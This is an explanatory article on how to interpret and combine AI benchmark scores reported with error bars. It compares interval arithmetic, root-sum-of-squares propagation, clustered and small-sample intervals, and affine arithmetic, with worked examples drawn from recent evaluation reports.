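# Combining benchmark scores that carry error bars: interval arithmetic, its alternatives and their limits

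## What ± means and two rules for calculating with it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers test a model. The benchmark score is the model's average result over that set, usually the share of answers it gets right. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, treats the test as an experiment and the score as a noisy estimate of roughly how the model would do on the much larger population of questions from which the test's questions might have come. A different sample of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. Asking the same questions again would also change the score for many models, because they choose their words partly at random. Researchers therefore often report a score with an error, such as 70 ± 4 percent.

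People average benchmark scores into an index, subtract one model's score from another's, multiply success rates together and fit curves through scores, and they often drop the error when they do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be noise. At the other extreme, a strict rule requires any calculation that starts from a value with a ± to end in a value with a ±. The new error must come from interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges and keeps every result that the inputs allow. Working scientists more often use the root-sum-of-squares rule, which gives smaller errors but needs more information. The two rules give different errors even for the average of two scores.

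### What the 4 in 70 ± 4 can mean

In a ± b, the number b is the half-width, which is half the length of the interval from a − b to a + b. Readers cannot tell from the sign alone how certain it is that the true value lies inside that interval.

The ± sign may give a guaranteed range. Suppose a grader marks 100 answers, finds 66 right and 26 wrong, and cannot decide about the other 8. The score on those 100 answers must then be between 66 and 74. Rounding errors and engineering tolerances also give guaranteed ranges.

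It may instead be a standard error, the typical distance that sampling alone would put between an estimate and the true value. For a test of n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score written as a fraction. A standard error does not set a maximum on how far the estimate can be from the true value. If the errors are normal (they follow the bell curve, which averages over many questions tend towards), the estimate lands within one standard error of the true value about 68% of the time.

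The 4 may instead be the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. If the measurement were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. When errors are normally distributed, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

At a score of 70%, ±4 points corresponds to a test of about 131 questions if 4 is the standard error, and about 504 if it is the 95% half-width. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% half-width will think the measurement is about twice as precise as it is.

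All of these meanings, and others, appear in print. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports standard errors over benchmark tasks. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), every ± is a standard deviation across random seeds, the numbers that start the random parts of a training run. This standard deviation measures how much single runs vary and does not shrink as researchers add runs. The standard error of the average of four runs would be half as large as the standard deviation. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark that tests AI agents on command-line tasks, and its version 2.1 leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex CLI program at 83.4% ± 2.2. Snorkel AI, a data company, describes the errors on version 2.0 entries as 95% confidence intervals. If the same holds for version 2.1, the standard error is about 1.1 points.

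*ListQA* (2026) reproduces an author checklist under which researchers should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Bars of one standard error are acceptable if labeled as such. Metrologists, who study measurement, advise against writing a standard error with ± because readers have long taken the sign to mean a range with a high level of confidence. Miller recommends putting the standard error in parentheses, as is common in other sciences. These conventions don't specify which sources of variation the reported error includes.

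### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each uncertain number by the range in which it lies, and works out the range of the result. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives the rules from elementary facts about inequalities. For x anywhere in [a, b] and y anywhere in [c, d]:

- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d].
- x − y lies in [a − d, b − c].
- x × y lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.
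- x ÷ y is x × (1/y), and 1/y lies in [1/d, 1/c], provided that zero is not in [c, d].

When you add or subtract two scores written with ±, their half-widths add. This holds for subtraction because x − y is largest when x is at the top of its range and y is at the bottom. Thus 70 ± 4 minus 60 ± 3 is 10 ± 7. The ratio of the same two scores lies between 66/63 and 74/57, which is [1.04, 1.30] after rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. Moore requires this outward rounding because ordinary rounding can cut off part of the range. The product, with the scores written as fractions, runs from 0.3762 to 0.4662. The midpoint of that range is 0.4212, while the product of the central values is 0.42, so after a multiplication it is safer to keep the two end points than to write the result as a ± around 0.42.

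If a function only rises, its values at the two ends of a range are the bounds on the result. For example, the base-10 logarithm of a number in [10, 1000] lies in [1, 3]. If a function only falls, the bounds are found the same way but in reverse order. Subtracting from 100 turns 70 ± 4 percent right into 30 ± 4 percent wrong, and taking the reciprocal turns a success rate between 0.66 and 0.74 into an average of 1.35 to 1.52 attempts per success, if the attempts are independent. If a function changes direction inside the range, its values at the turning points must be checked too. The square of a number in [−1, 1] lies in [0, 1], because both ends give 1 and the turning point gives 0.

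Interval arithmetic guarantees that if every input lies in its range, the result lies in the computed range, however the inputs are related. That range can be wider than necessary when one quantity appears several times in a formula (the dependency problem).

Ramon Moore conceived interval analysis in 1958, as Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster write in his obituary, *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016). Others had calculated with ranges before. Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) was the first to collect the known results, his own and others', according to Alefeld in *Ramon E. Moore and 45 Years of Interval Analysis*. Interval analysis was meant to control both the error from inexact input data and the error from rounding during computation.

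Moore shows the use of this with a sequence in which each number follows from the one before: Iₙ = 1 − n × Iₙ₋₁, starting from I₀ = 0.63212… Rounding I₀ to 0.63 and then calculating exactly gives I₇ = 10.8. The true value is 0.112, and the ordinary calculation gives no sign of the error. Starting from the interval [0.63, 0.64] instead gives [0.36, 0.37], [0.26, 0.28], [0.16, 0.22] and so on to [−39.6, 10.8]. Step n multiplies the width by n, so after seven steps the width has grown 5,040-fold, from 0.01 to 50.4, which shows how much accuracy has been lost. Running the same relation backwards from I₇ in [0.11, 0.12] divides the width by n at each step, so accuracy improves and I₀ is fixed to within about 0.000002.

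Intervals bound only the errors they cover, as one of Moore's own stories illustrates. A physicist distrusted some computer results and suspected rounding error. Moore and the physicist reran the computation with intervals and found that rounding could account for no more than one unit in the sixth decimal digit. The fault was in the mathematical description of the physical process, which the intervals did not cover.

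### Variance, correlation and the root-sum-of-squares rule

In 1968 Moore reported a frequent suggestion to use intervals that contain the true value with high probability, since the equations are only approximate anyway. A doctoral student's early experiments, which stored each number as a mean and a variance, were encouraging. But Moore found it hard to work out in what sense such an interval contained the exact result, and with what probability. Sampling theory answers this for benchmark scores, though it needs assumptions that interval arithmetic does not.

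Let X be a test score and μ its expected value, the average over all the samples of questions that might have come up. The variance of X is the average of (X − μ)², and its square root, σ, is the standard error. For two scores X and Y, the covariance is the average of (X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y). It is positive if the two scores tend to be above or below their expected values together. Dividing the covariance by σ_X σ_Y gives the error correlation ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1.

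Now take a weighted sum, wX + vY. Its error is w times the error of X plus v times the error of Y. Squaring this and averaging gives

Var(wX + vY) = w²σ_X² + v²σ_Y² + 2wvρσ_Xσ_Y.

A sum of many scores has one squared term for each score and one such cross term for each pair. The formula is exact for sums and differences. The international guide to measurement uncertainty extends it to products, ratios and curves by approximating them as straight lines near the measured values, which works well when the errors are small.

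If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the cross terms vanish. The combined standard error is then the square root of the sum of the squared weighted standard errors, which is known as the root-sum-of-squares rule. Miller uses it for the difference between two models whose developers report their scores separately, where the standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). This is smaller than SE_A + SE_B because independent errors partly cancel, and both scores are unlikely to be far off in directions that make the errors add up.

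When ρ = 1 and the weights are positive, the errors don't cancel and the standard errors add. In an example from metrology, a technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against a single standard resistor, whose standard error is 0.1 ohm, and connects the ten in series. The root-sum-of-squares rule gives a standard error of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance, but the correct figure is 1 ohm because any error in the standard resistor shifts all ten values in the same direction.

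### The average of 70 ± 4 and 60 ± 3

Interval arithmetic gives [123, 137] as the sum of [66, 74] and [57, 63]. Half of that is [61.5, 68.5], so the average is 65 ± 3.5. The root-sum-of-squares rule gives a half-width of √(4² + 3²)/2, so the average is 65 ± 2.5. Wolfram's *Numbers with Uncertainty* lists functions for both approaches, Interval for the "worst case" and Around for "average case" uncertainty.

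Both answers are special cases of a general formula. If the errors have correlation ρ, the half-width is √(25 + 24ρ)/2, which is 2.5 at ρ = 0, about 3.0 at ρ = 0.5, and 3.5 at ρ = 1. At ρ = −1 it falls to 0.5 because the errors nearly cancel. The formula is for standard errors, but it also works for 95% half-widths if the errors are normal, because each half-width is 1.96 times the standard error. Both inputs must be of the same kind, so if the 4 is a standard error and the 3 is a 95% half-width, one of them has to be converted first.

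We can calculate how often each of the two intervals contains the true average under each meaning of ±. For guaranteed ranges, this requires an extra assumption, and here we assume that every value in the range is equally likely.

| What the 4 and the 3 are | Errors | ± 2.5 contains the true average | ± 3.5 contains the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed half-widths | independent | 92% | 100% |
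| Guaranteed half-widths | ρ = 1 | 71% | 100% |
| Standard errors, normal | independent | 68% | 84% |
| Standard errors, normal | ρ = 1 | 52% | 68% |
| 95% half-widths, normal | independent | 95% | 99.4% |
| 95% half-widths, normal | ρ = 1 | 84% | 95% |

Interval arithmetic guarantees that its result contains the true value only if the input intervals are certain to contain theirs. If the inputs are standard errors, 65 ± 3.5 misses the true average about one time in six when the errors are independent, and it can miss more often when they are not. The narrower 65 ± 2.5 is a 95% interval in only one row of the table, which requires independent errors. If independence is wrongly assumed, its coverage is 84% instead.

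The figures 70 ± 4 and 60 ± 3 are not enough to decide which answer is right. We also need to know what kind of error each ± denotes and how far the two errors move together. Even that is enough only if the stated errors account for the main reasons the scores might be wrong.

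## Finding out what a stated error covers

Anyone combining two benchmark scores first has to put their errors into the same form and check that both cover the same sources of variation. Published results often omit this information, but a reader can recover much of it from the score and the number of questions.

### Converting errors to a common form

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, as long as the test has enough questions for the errors to be roughly normal. It is harder to tell whether the printed number is a standard error.

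*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows 95% confidence intervals on its chart of overall capability, bars of one standard error on the next chart, and an unlabelled ± beside the scores in its results table. The table gives GLM-5.2 a score of 75.3 ± 2.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI ran as a set of 489 real software problems. The standard error of a score s on n problems is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 1.95 points here. The 2.0 is therefore one standard error, and the 95% interval is 75.3 ± 3.8. The same table gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.6 ± 2.8, but the standard error for that score on 489 problems should also be about 2.0. An error of 2.8 would fit about 250 problems, so CAISI may have run that model on only about half of the set.

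Two weeks later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The bars on its benchmark chart are 95% intervals. A reader who compared the two reports' benchmark charts by eye would think the later scores were about half as precise as they are.

Arawjo (2026) warns in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that people read error bars as almost certain to contain the true value, even when the bars show only one standard error. Arawjo writes that Google DeepMind has reported accuracy with standard errors, while Scale AI's leaderboard calls its ± a "range". Arawjo came across only one report with 95% intervals as error bars, from the evaluation group METR. The research group Epoch AI describes its bars as "a confidence interval of plus and minus one standard error".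 This is correct for a 68% interval, but a reader who wants a 95% interval has to double the width of the bars.

If the number of questions is missing too, the cautious choice is to treat an unlabelled ± as a standard error, since this gives the wider 95% interval.

### Separating the choice of questions from the randomness of answers

Miller separates the two sources of variation in a score, the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. Let xᵢ be the average score the model would get on question i over a great many attempts, and let σᵢ² be the variance of a single attempt around that average. Var(x) is then the variance of xᵢ from question to question, and E[σ²] is the average of σᵢ². With one answer to each of n independent questions,

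Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n.

If the model answers each question K times and the evaluator averages the scores, E[σ²] becomes E[σ²]/K. Var(x) stays the same, because extra answers provide no information about questions that are not in the test.

In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points with one answer per question, 4.1 with two and 3.5 with four. Collecting more answers per question can't reduce it below about 2.9 points, which is the standard error from a single answer to each of 300 questions.

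Evaluators sometimes try to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Miller advises against this. In a true-or-false version of the example, zero temperature makes the model always give its likelier answer, so every xᵢ becomes 0 or 1. E[σ²] disappears, but Var(x) triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, but repeated answers can no longer reduce any of it. For tests that need no written reasoning, Miller prefers to score the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which removes E[σ²] without changing the model's behavior.

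Miller also warns against treating all K × n answers as independent. CAISI's table seems to contain an example in PUMaC 2024, a mathematics benchmark with 55 problems. All five models' scores on it are whole numbers of correct answers out of 220, and all five errors equal √(s(1 − s)/220) to the printed digit. These figures would result if CAISI collected four answers per problem and counted them as 220 separate questions. GLM-5.2's result was 95.5 ± 1.4. If the model tends to fail the same problems every time, the standard error for new problems of this type could be as high as 2.8.

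Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, report both sources of variation side by side. Their benchmark has 100 software tasks, written by engineers for codebases they know, and seven models attempted nearly all of them five times each. These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Score | 95% half-width, task sampling | 95% half-width, run to run |
|---|---|---|---|
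| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 |

The task-sampling figure is 1.96 times the standard error of the 100 task averages, so it also includes the run-to-run noise that remains after averaging five attempts per task. Removing that noise would narrow Opus's ±4.7 only to about ±4.3. Vrdoljak and colleagues would need more tasks to be much more certain how Opus does on tasks like these.

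To calculate the run-to-run figure, Vrdoljak and colleagues score the whole benchmark separately for each of the five rounds and multiply the standard deviation of the five totals by 1.96/√5. Five totals give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.78, which widens Opus's ±1.9 to ±2.7. Fable's ±0.4 is probably too small as well. Its scores on the same task vary more between runs than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Over 500 independent runs, this implies at least about ±1.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues say that Fable's variability averages out across tasks, but the ±1.5 already accounts for that averaging. The five totals may have been close together by chance.

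Vrdoljak and colleagues include run-to-run intervals so that readers can compare their results with Terminal-Bench and with DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. The interval in GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench score of 83.4 ± 2.2 therefore covers how much the score might change if the agent repeated the same tasks, but not the effect of choosing different tasks. According to Arawjo, Anthropic labels recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by recalculating a result from repeated resamples of the observed data. Taken literally, the label means that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed, so these bars too would cover only run-to-run variation.

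### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above assume independent questions. But many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, or the same problem translated into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong.

Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

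Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If scores in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If questions in a group are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated as the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

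| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

These figures are from 2024. The ratio depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so it may be different for current models.

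Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of drawing the same number of problems from fewer sources. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer problems from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that produces many variants of each problem from a template, and then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 different templates and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, but its coverage (how often it contained the true score) fell from 99% to 51%.

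The usual correction does not fully solve the problem when there are few groups. Qiu also tried a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, and with ten templates its intervals covered the true score 85% of the time. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two of the 12 code repositories in SWE-bench Verified, intervals from a bootstrap over repositories covered the true score 53% of the time. With a single repository, coverage was zero because there is nothing to resample.

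Qiu's remedy is to use earlier results to estimate r, the correlation between two questions from the same source. If each source supplies m questions, the width of the ordinary interval should be multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)r). For GSM-Symbolic r was about 0.74, so ten variants per template call for an interval about 2.8 times as wide. Widening intervals this way brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy on the concentrated tests. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as results from ten. But r differs between models, and Qiu did not show that a value from one model can be used to plan the evaluation of another.

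Evaluators still publish errors that seem to ignore grouping. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in CAISI's table, tests whether a model can turn 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and scores each attempt on 16 capability flags. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 ± 0.9 percent of the flags. For all four models with a stated error, the error is about what 2,000 independent flags would give, and three attempts at each flaw would produce about that many (41 × 16 × 3 = 1,968). But the flags are steps towards one complete attack, so a model that gets stuck early misses most of the later ones too. If all flags for a flaw succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be 6.4 points. The right figure lies between these two extremes. In the joint report two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on the same benchmark, which is higher by almost three times the published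 standard error. An understated error could explain the difference, but so could a change of settings.

The ExpertCrowd-SWE intervals treat the 100 tasks as independent, although only 17 engineers wrote them. If tasks by the same engineer resemble each other, those intervals are too narrow as well.

### Few questions, or no failures at all

Suppose a model completes 30 independent trials without a failure. The observed failure rate is 0, so √(s(1 − s)/n) is also 0, and the usual 95% interval is 0 ± 0. Yet a model that fails 5% of the time would pass all 30 trials about one time in five.

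After 30 trials with no failures, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate f at which that result would have a 5% chance. The chance of no failures in 30 trials is (1 − f)³⁰, which equals 5% when f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

Current reports contain results like this. CAISI lists GPT-5.5 at 100.0 ± 0.0 on a set of 30 mathematics problems. In the joint report, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome of an attack, on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If those flaws are a random sample of similar ones, the exact upper bound on its success rate is 7.0%.

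Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on small benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average over many questions as normally distributed.) They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. The ordinary bootstrap also performed badly, because if a model answers all 30 questions correctly, every resample is also all correct and the interval has zero width.

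For single scores they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The usual formula takes its standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval instead tries every possible true value, works out the standard error that this value would produce, and keeps the values that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed score. With z = 1.96, its end points are

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

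They always lie between 0 and 1, and the interval has some width even when s is 0 or 1.

The Bayesian method starts by treating every true rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S successes in n trials, the true rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval.

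Here are the two-sided 95% intervals for the failure rate after 30 trials, in percent. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same kind of exact calculation as the 9.5% bound, but allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one side.

| Method | 0 failures in 30 | 2 failures in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0 to 0 | −2.3 to 15.6 |
| Wilson | 0 to 11.4 | 1.8 to 21.3 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 11.6 | 0.8 to 22.1 |
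| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 0.1 to 11.2 | 2.0 to 21.4 |

The three better methods nearly agree, so the choice among them matters much less than avoiding the usual formula. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. The simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered the true value at least as often as the usual ones.

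In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues of benchmarks with grouped questions, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the stated coverage at every benchmark size.

None of the better intervals is symmetric around the observed rate, so further calculations should use both end points rather than a single ±.

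### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The right error also depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The average score can serve as an estimate of either, but the errors differ. In Miller's notation, with independent questions and K answers to each, the standard errors are:

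- for benchmark accuracy, √(E[σ²]/(Kn));
- for generalized accuracy, √((Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n).

The error for benchmark accuracy shrinks towards zero as the model answers each question more times. An evaluator needs at least two answers per question to estimate this error, because a single answer does not show how much the model's answers to that question vary. CAISI seems to have used a pooled error for its PUMaC scores, √((Var(x) + E[σ²])/(Kn)), which is too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalized accuracy.

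NIST compared several ways of calculating the errors, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each model's ability, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. They need more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

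Mixed models also estimate how much of the variation lies between questions and how much lies between repeated answers to the same question. NIST compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their results differed more from question to question. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their results differed less from question to question. Repeated answers would therefore improve the estimate of generalized accuracy more on the logic task, while on the table task the improvement would come mainly from adding questions.

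Combining an error for benchmark accuracy with an error for generalized accuracy gives an error that applies to neither. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus leads Astra by 3.6 points. The root-sum-of-squares rule gives 3.6 ± 2.4 with the two run-to-run errors, so Opus is probably better on these 100 tasks. With the two task-sampling errors it gives 3.6 ± 7.2, which leaves open whether Opus would also lead on other tasks of this kind. The narrower interval from comparing the models task by task leaves this open too. If one leaderboard had published Opus's run-to-run error and another had published Astra's task-sampling error, the same rule would combine these mismatched errors into 3.6 ± 5.8.

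NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator, who should state which accuracy they mean. Generalized accuracy is usually what matters for claims about what a model can do, but the wider population of tasks can be unusual. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their 100 tasks because they were hard for current models, so their task-sampling intervals apply to other tasks selected in the same way.

A reader who has only a run-to-run error can still put an upper limit on the error it leaves out. For scores between 0 and 1 on independent questions, the standard error for generalized accuracy is at most about √(s(1 − s)/n), however many times the model answered each question. For Opus, the limit is ±9.2 at 95% confidence, about twice the published ±4.7, because partial credit and repeated runs made the task averages less variable than single right-or-wrong answers. The true error can exceed the limit when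 questions are grouped, and no formula in this section accounts for wrong answer keys or faulty graders.

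## Applying interval arithmetic to formulas that combine scores

Once all the input errors are of the same kind and cover the same sources of variation, interval arithmetic can carry them through a formula. One such formula is the F1 score, which rates how well a model finds things, such as bugs in code. It combines precision P, the share of the model's alarms that are real bugs, with recall R, the share of the real bugs that the model finds. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both P and R are high. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (Taldir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how well 14 language models detect numerical errors in C code. Suppose a model's precision lies between 0.70 and 0.80 and its recall between 0.60 and 0.70. The central values give an F1 of 0.696.

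### The calculation in five steps

1. **Convert the inputs to ranges**, such as 95% intervals. Cut off any part of a range below 0 or above 1. This loses no coverage, because the true share cannot lie there, and it can tighten the result. If recall were 0.97 ± 0.05, the impossible value 1.02 would put the top of the F1 range at 0.897, while a recall of 1 puts it at 0.889.
2. **Write the formula so that each quantity appears once.** In 2PR/(P + R), both P and R appear twice. Dividing the top and bottom by PR gives 2/(1/P + 1/R).
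3. **Evaluate the end points.** 1/P lies between 1.2500 and 1.4286, and 1/R between 1.4286 and 1.6667. Their sum lies between 2.6786 and 3.0953, so F1 lies between 0.6461 and 0.7467.
4. **Cut the result at 0 and 1 if it is a share.** This changes nothing here, but formulas with repeated quantities can produce averages above 100%.
5. **Round outwards, and only at the end.** F1 lies in [0.646, 0.747], or in [0.64, 0.75] to two decimals.

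### When a quantity appears more than once

Skipping the second step gives a range three times as wide. The numerator 2PR lies in [0.84, 1.12] and the denominator P + R in [1.30, 1.50], so the quotient lies in [0.560, 0.862]. The extra width comes from the dependency problem. The lower end, for example, uses a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.60 in the numerator but 0.80 and 0.70 in the denominator, and no model can have both pairs of values at once.

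The extra width can change a decision. Suppose a company will only use a bug finder with an F1 of at least 0.60. *Towards Puffin* (Gray, De Angelis and Ferson, 2021) lets a comparison between ranges return true, false or "dunno". For this model, the direct calculation returns "dunno", but the rewritten formula returns true, so the model passes.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, use x − x as an extreme case. If x lies in [2, 5], interval subtraction gives [−3, 3] instead of zero. Another of their examples, x(10 − x), is the same formula up to scale as s(1 − s), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. For s in [0.3, 0.5], the direct calculation gives [0.15, 0.35], but the true range, [0.21, 0.25], is a fifth as wide. More precise measurement narrows both ranges but doesn't solve the problem. For s in [0.39, 0.41], the direct range is still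 five times too wide. In a chain of calculations, the overestimates from each step tend to multiply.

Moore proved that interval arithmetic gives the exact range when each quantity appears at most once in the formula. The other conditions, which Walster lists in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*, are that the formula uses only basic arithmetic on finite numbers and never divides by zero. The rewritten F1 formula breaks the last condition if the range for recall starts at 0. When a quantity repeats, the calculated range may be wider than necessary but still contains every possible value, as Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta point out in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*.

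A repeated score is easy to miss when a calculation takes several steps. The average of 70 ± 4 and 60 ± 3 is 65 ± 3.5. Subtracting the first score from this average gives −5 ± 7.5. But the average already includes the first score, so the difference simplifies to half of (60 ± 3) − (70 ± 4), which is −5 ± 3.5.

Compilers can also reintroduce repeated variables into a formula. *Single Use Expressions, Optimizing Compilers, and Rounding* gives the example of 1/(1 + a/b), which a compiler may turn into b/(a + b) to save a division. With a and b both in [10, 20], this change widens the computed range from [0.33, 0.67] to [0.25, 1].

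### Removing the needless width

Rewriting the formula takes only a little algebra, so it is worth trying first. For example, if an older model scores A and a new one scores B, the new model removes a share (B − A)/(1 − A) of the older model's errors. If A is 60 ± 3 percent and B is 70 ± 4 percent, calculating this share directly gives [0.069, 0.460]. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − B)/(1 − A) uses each score once and gives the narrower interval [0.081, 0.396].

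Some formulas have no such form. One example is a weighted average of these two scores, (wA + vB)/(w + v), in which the evaluator is unsure of the weights and lets each be anything from 1 to 2. Interval arithmetic puts this average between 31% and 137%. Evaluating the formula at all 16 combinations of the ends of the four input ranges gives a much narrower range, from 60.0% to 70.4%. *Interval analysis*, part of the guide to the Python library PyUncertainNumber, lists this technique as the vertex method.

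Checking the end points of the input ranges is enough to find the range of the result if the result only rises or only falls as any one input changes while the others stay fixed. From any point in the ranges, you can then move each input in turn to one of its ends without lowering the result, so some combination of ends gives the maximum. The same argument works for the minimum. Averages, differences, products and F1 meet this condition. F1 rises with both precision and recall, so it needs only two evaluations of the original formula, one at the two lower ends and one at the two upper ends. If the directions are unknown, nine inputs need 512 evaluations, which is still trivial for a computer.

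Checking only the ends of each range fails when the formula's highest or lowest value lies between them. Rmazing's *Error propagation based on interval arithmetics*, a blog post about a package for the R language, adds a grid of points between the ends. For x² − x + 1 with x in [−2, 1], the true minimum is 0.75. The ends alone give 1, and a grid of 100 points gives 0.75023. A grid can still miss the extreme value slightly, so the resulting range isn't guaranteed to contain every possible value.

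Subdivision keeps the guarantee by cutting each input range into pieces, applying interval arithmetic to every combination of pieces, and taking the lowest and highest ends of all the results. With ten pieces per input, the needless width in the direct F1 calculation falls to about a tenth. But two inputs then require 100 interval calculations, and nine would require a billion. *Reducing Multi-Variable Range Estimation* (Lorkowski et al., 2014) explains that computing an exact range is NP-hard in general, so the time any method takes probably has to grow exponentially in some cases. Subdivision suits formulas that have only a few inputs and switch between rising and falling as an input increases.

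Affine arithmetic instead tracks the source of each error. It writes a quantity as a central value plus a multiple of each source of error, where each source is an unknown number e between −1 and 1. The two scores become A = 60 + 3e₁ and B = 70 + 4e₂, and their average is 65 + 1.5e₁ + 2e₂. Subtracting B from the average gives −5 + 1.5e₁ − 2e₂, which is −5 ± 3.5. The half-width is correct without rewriting the formula, because e₂ is the same source in the average and in B, so its terms partly cancel.

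Two scores can also share a source from the start. Suppose 2 points of each half-width come from a common grader that may be too strict or too lenient:

- A = 60 + 2g + e₁
- B = 70 + 2g + 2e₂

The grader's error g cancels in the difference, which narrows from 10 ± 7 to 10 ± 3, but not in the average, which stays at 65 ± 3.5.

Sums and differences are exact in affine arithmetic, apart from rounding. A product or quotient is not a sum of multiples of the sources, so the method replaces it with the nearest such sum and adds a new source to cover the approximation error. Stolfi and de Figueiredo multiply 30 − 4e₁ + 2e₂ by 20 + 3e₁ + e₃. The true range is [528, 675]. Affine arithmetic gives [496, 704], 1.42 times as wide, and interval arithmetic gives [384, 864], 3.26 times as wide.

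Here is what each method gives for F1:

| Method | Range for F1 | Width compared with the exact range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interval calculation | [0.560, 0.862] | 3.00 |
| Rewritten formula | [0.646, 0.747] | 1.00 |
| End points | [0.646, 0.747] | 1.00 |
| Subdivision, 4 combinations | [0.600, 0.800] | 1.99 |
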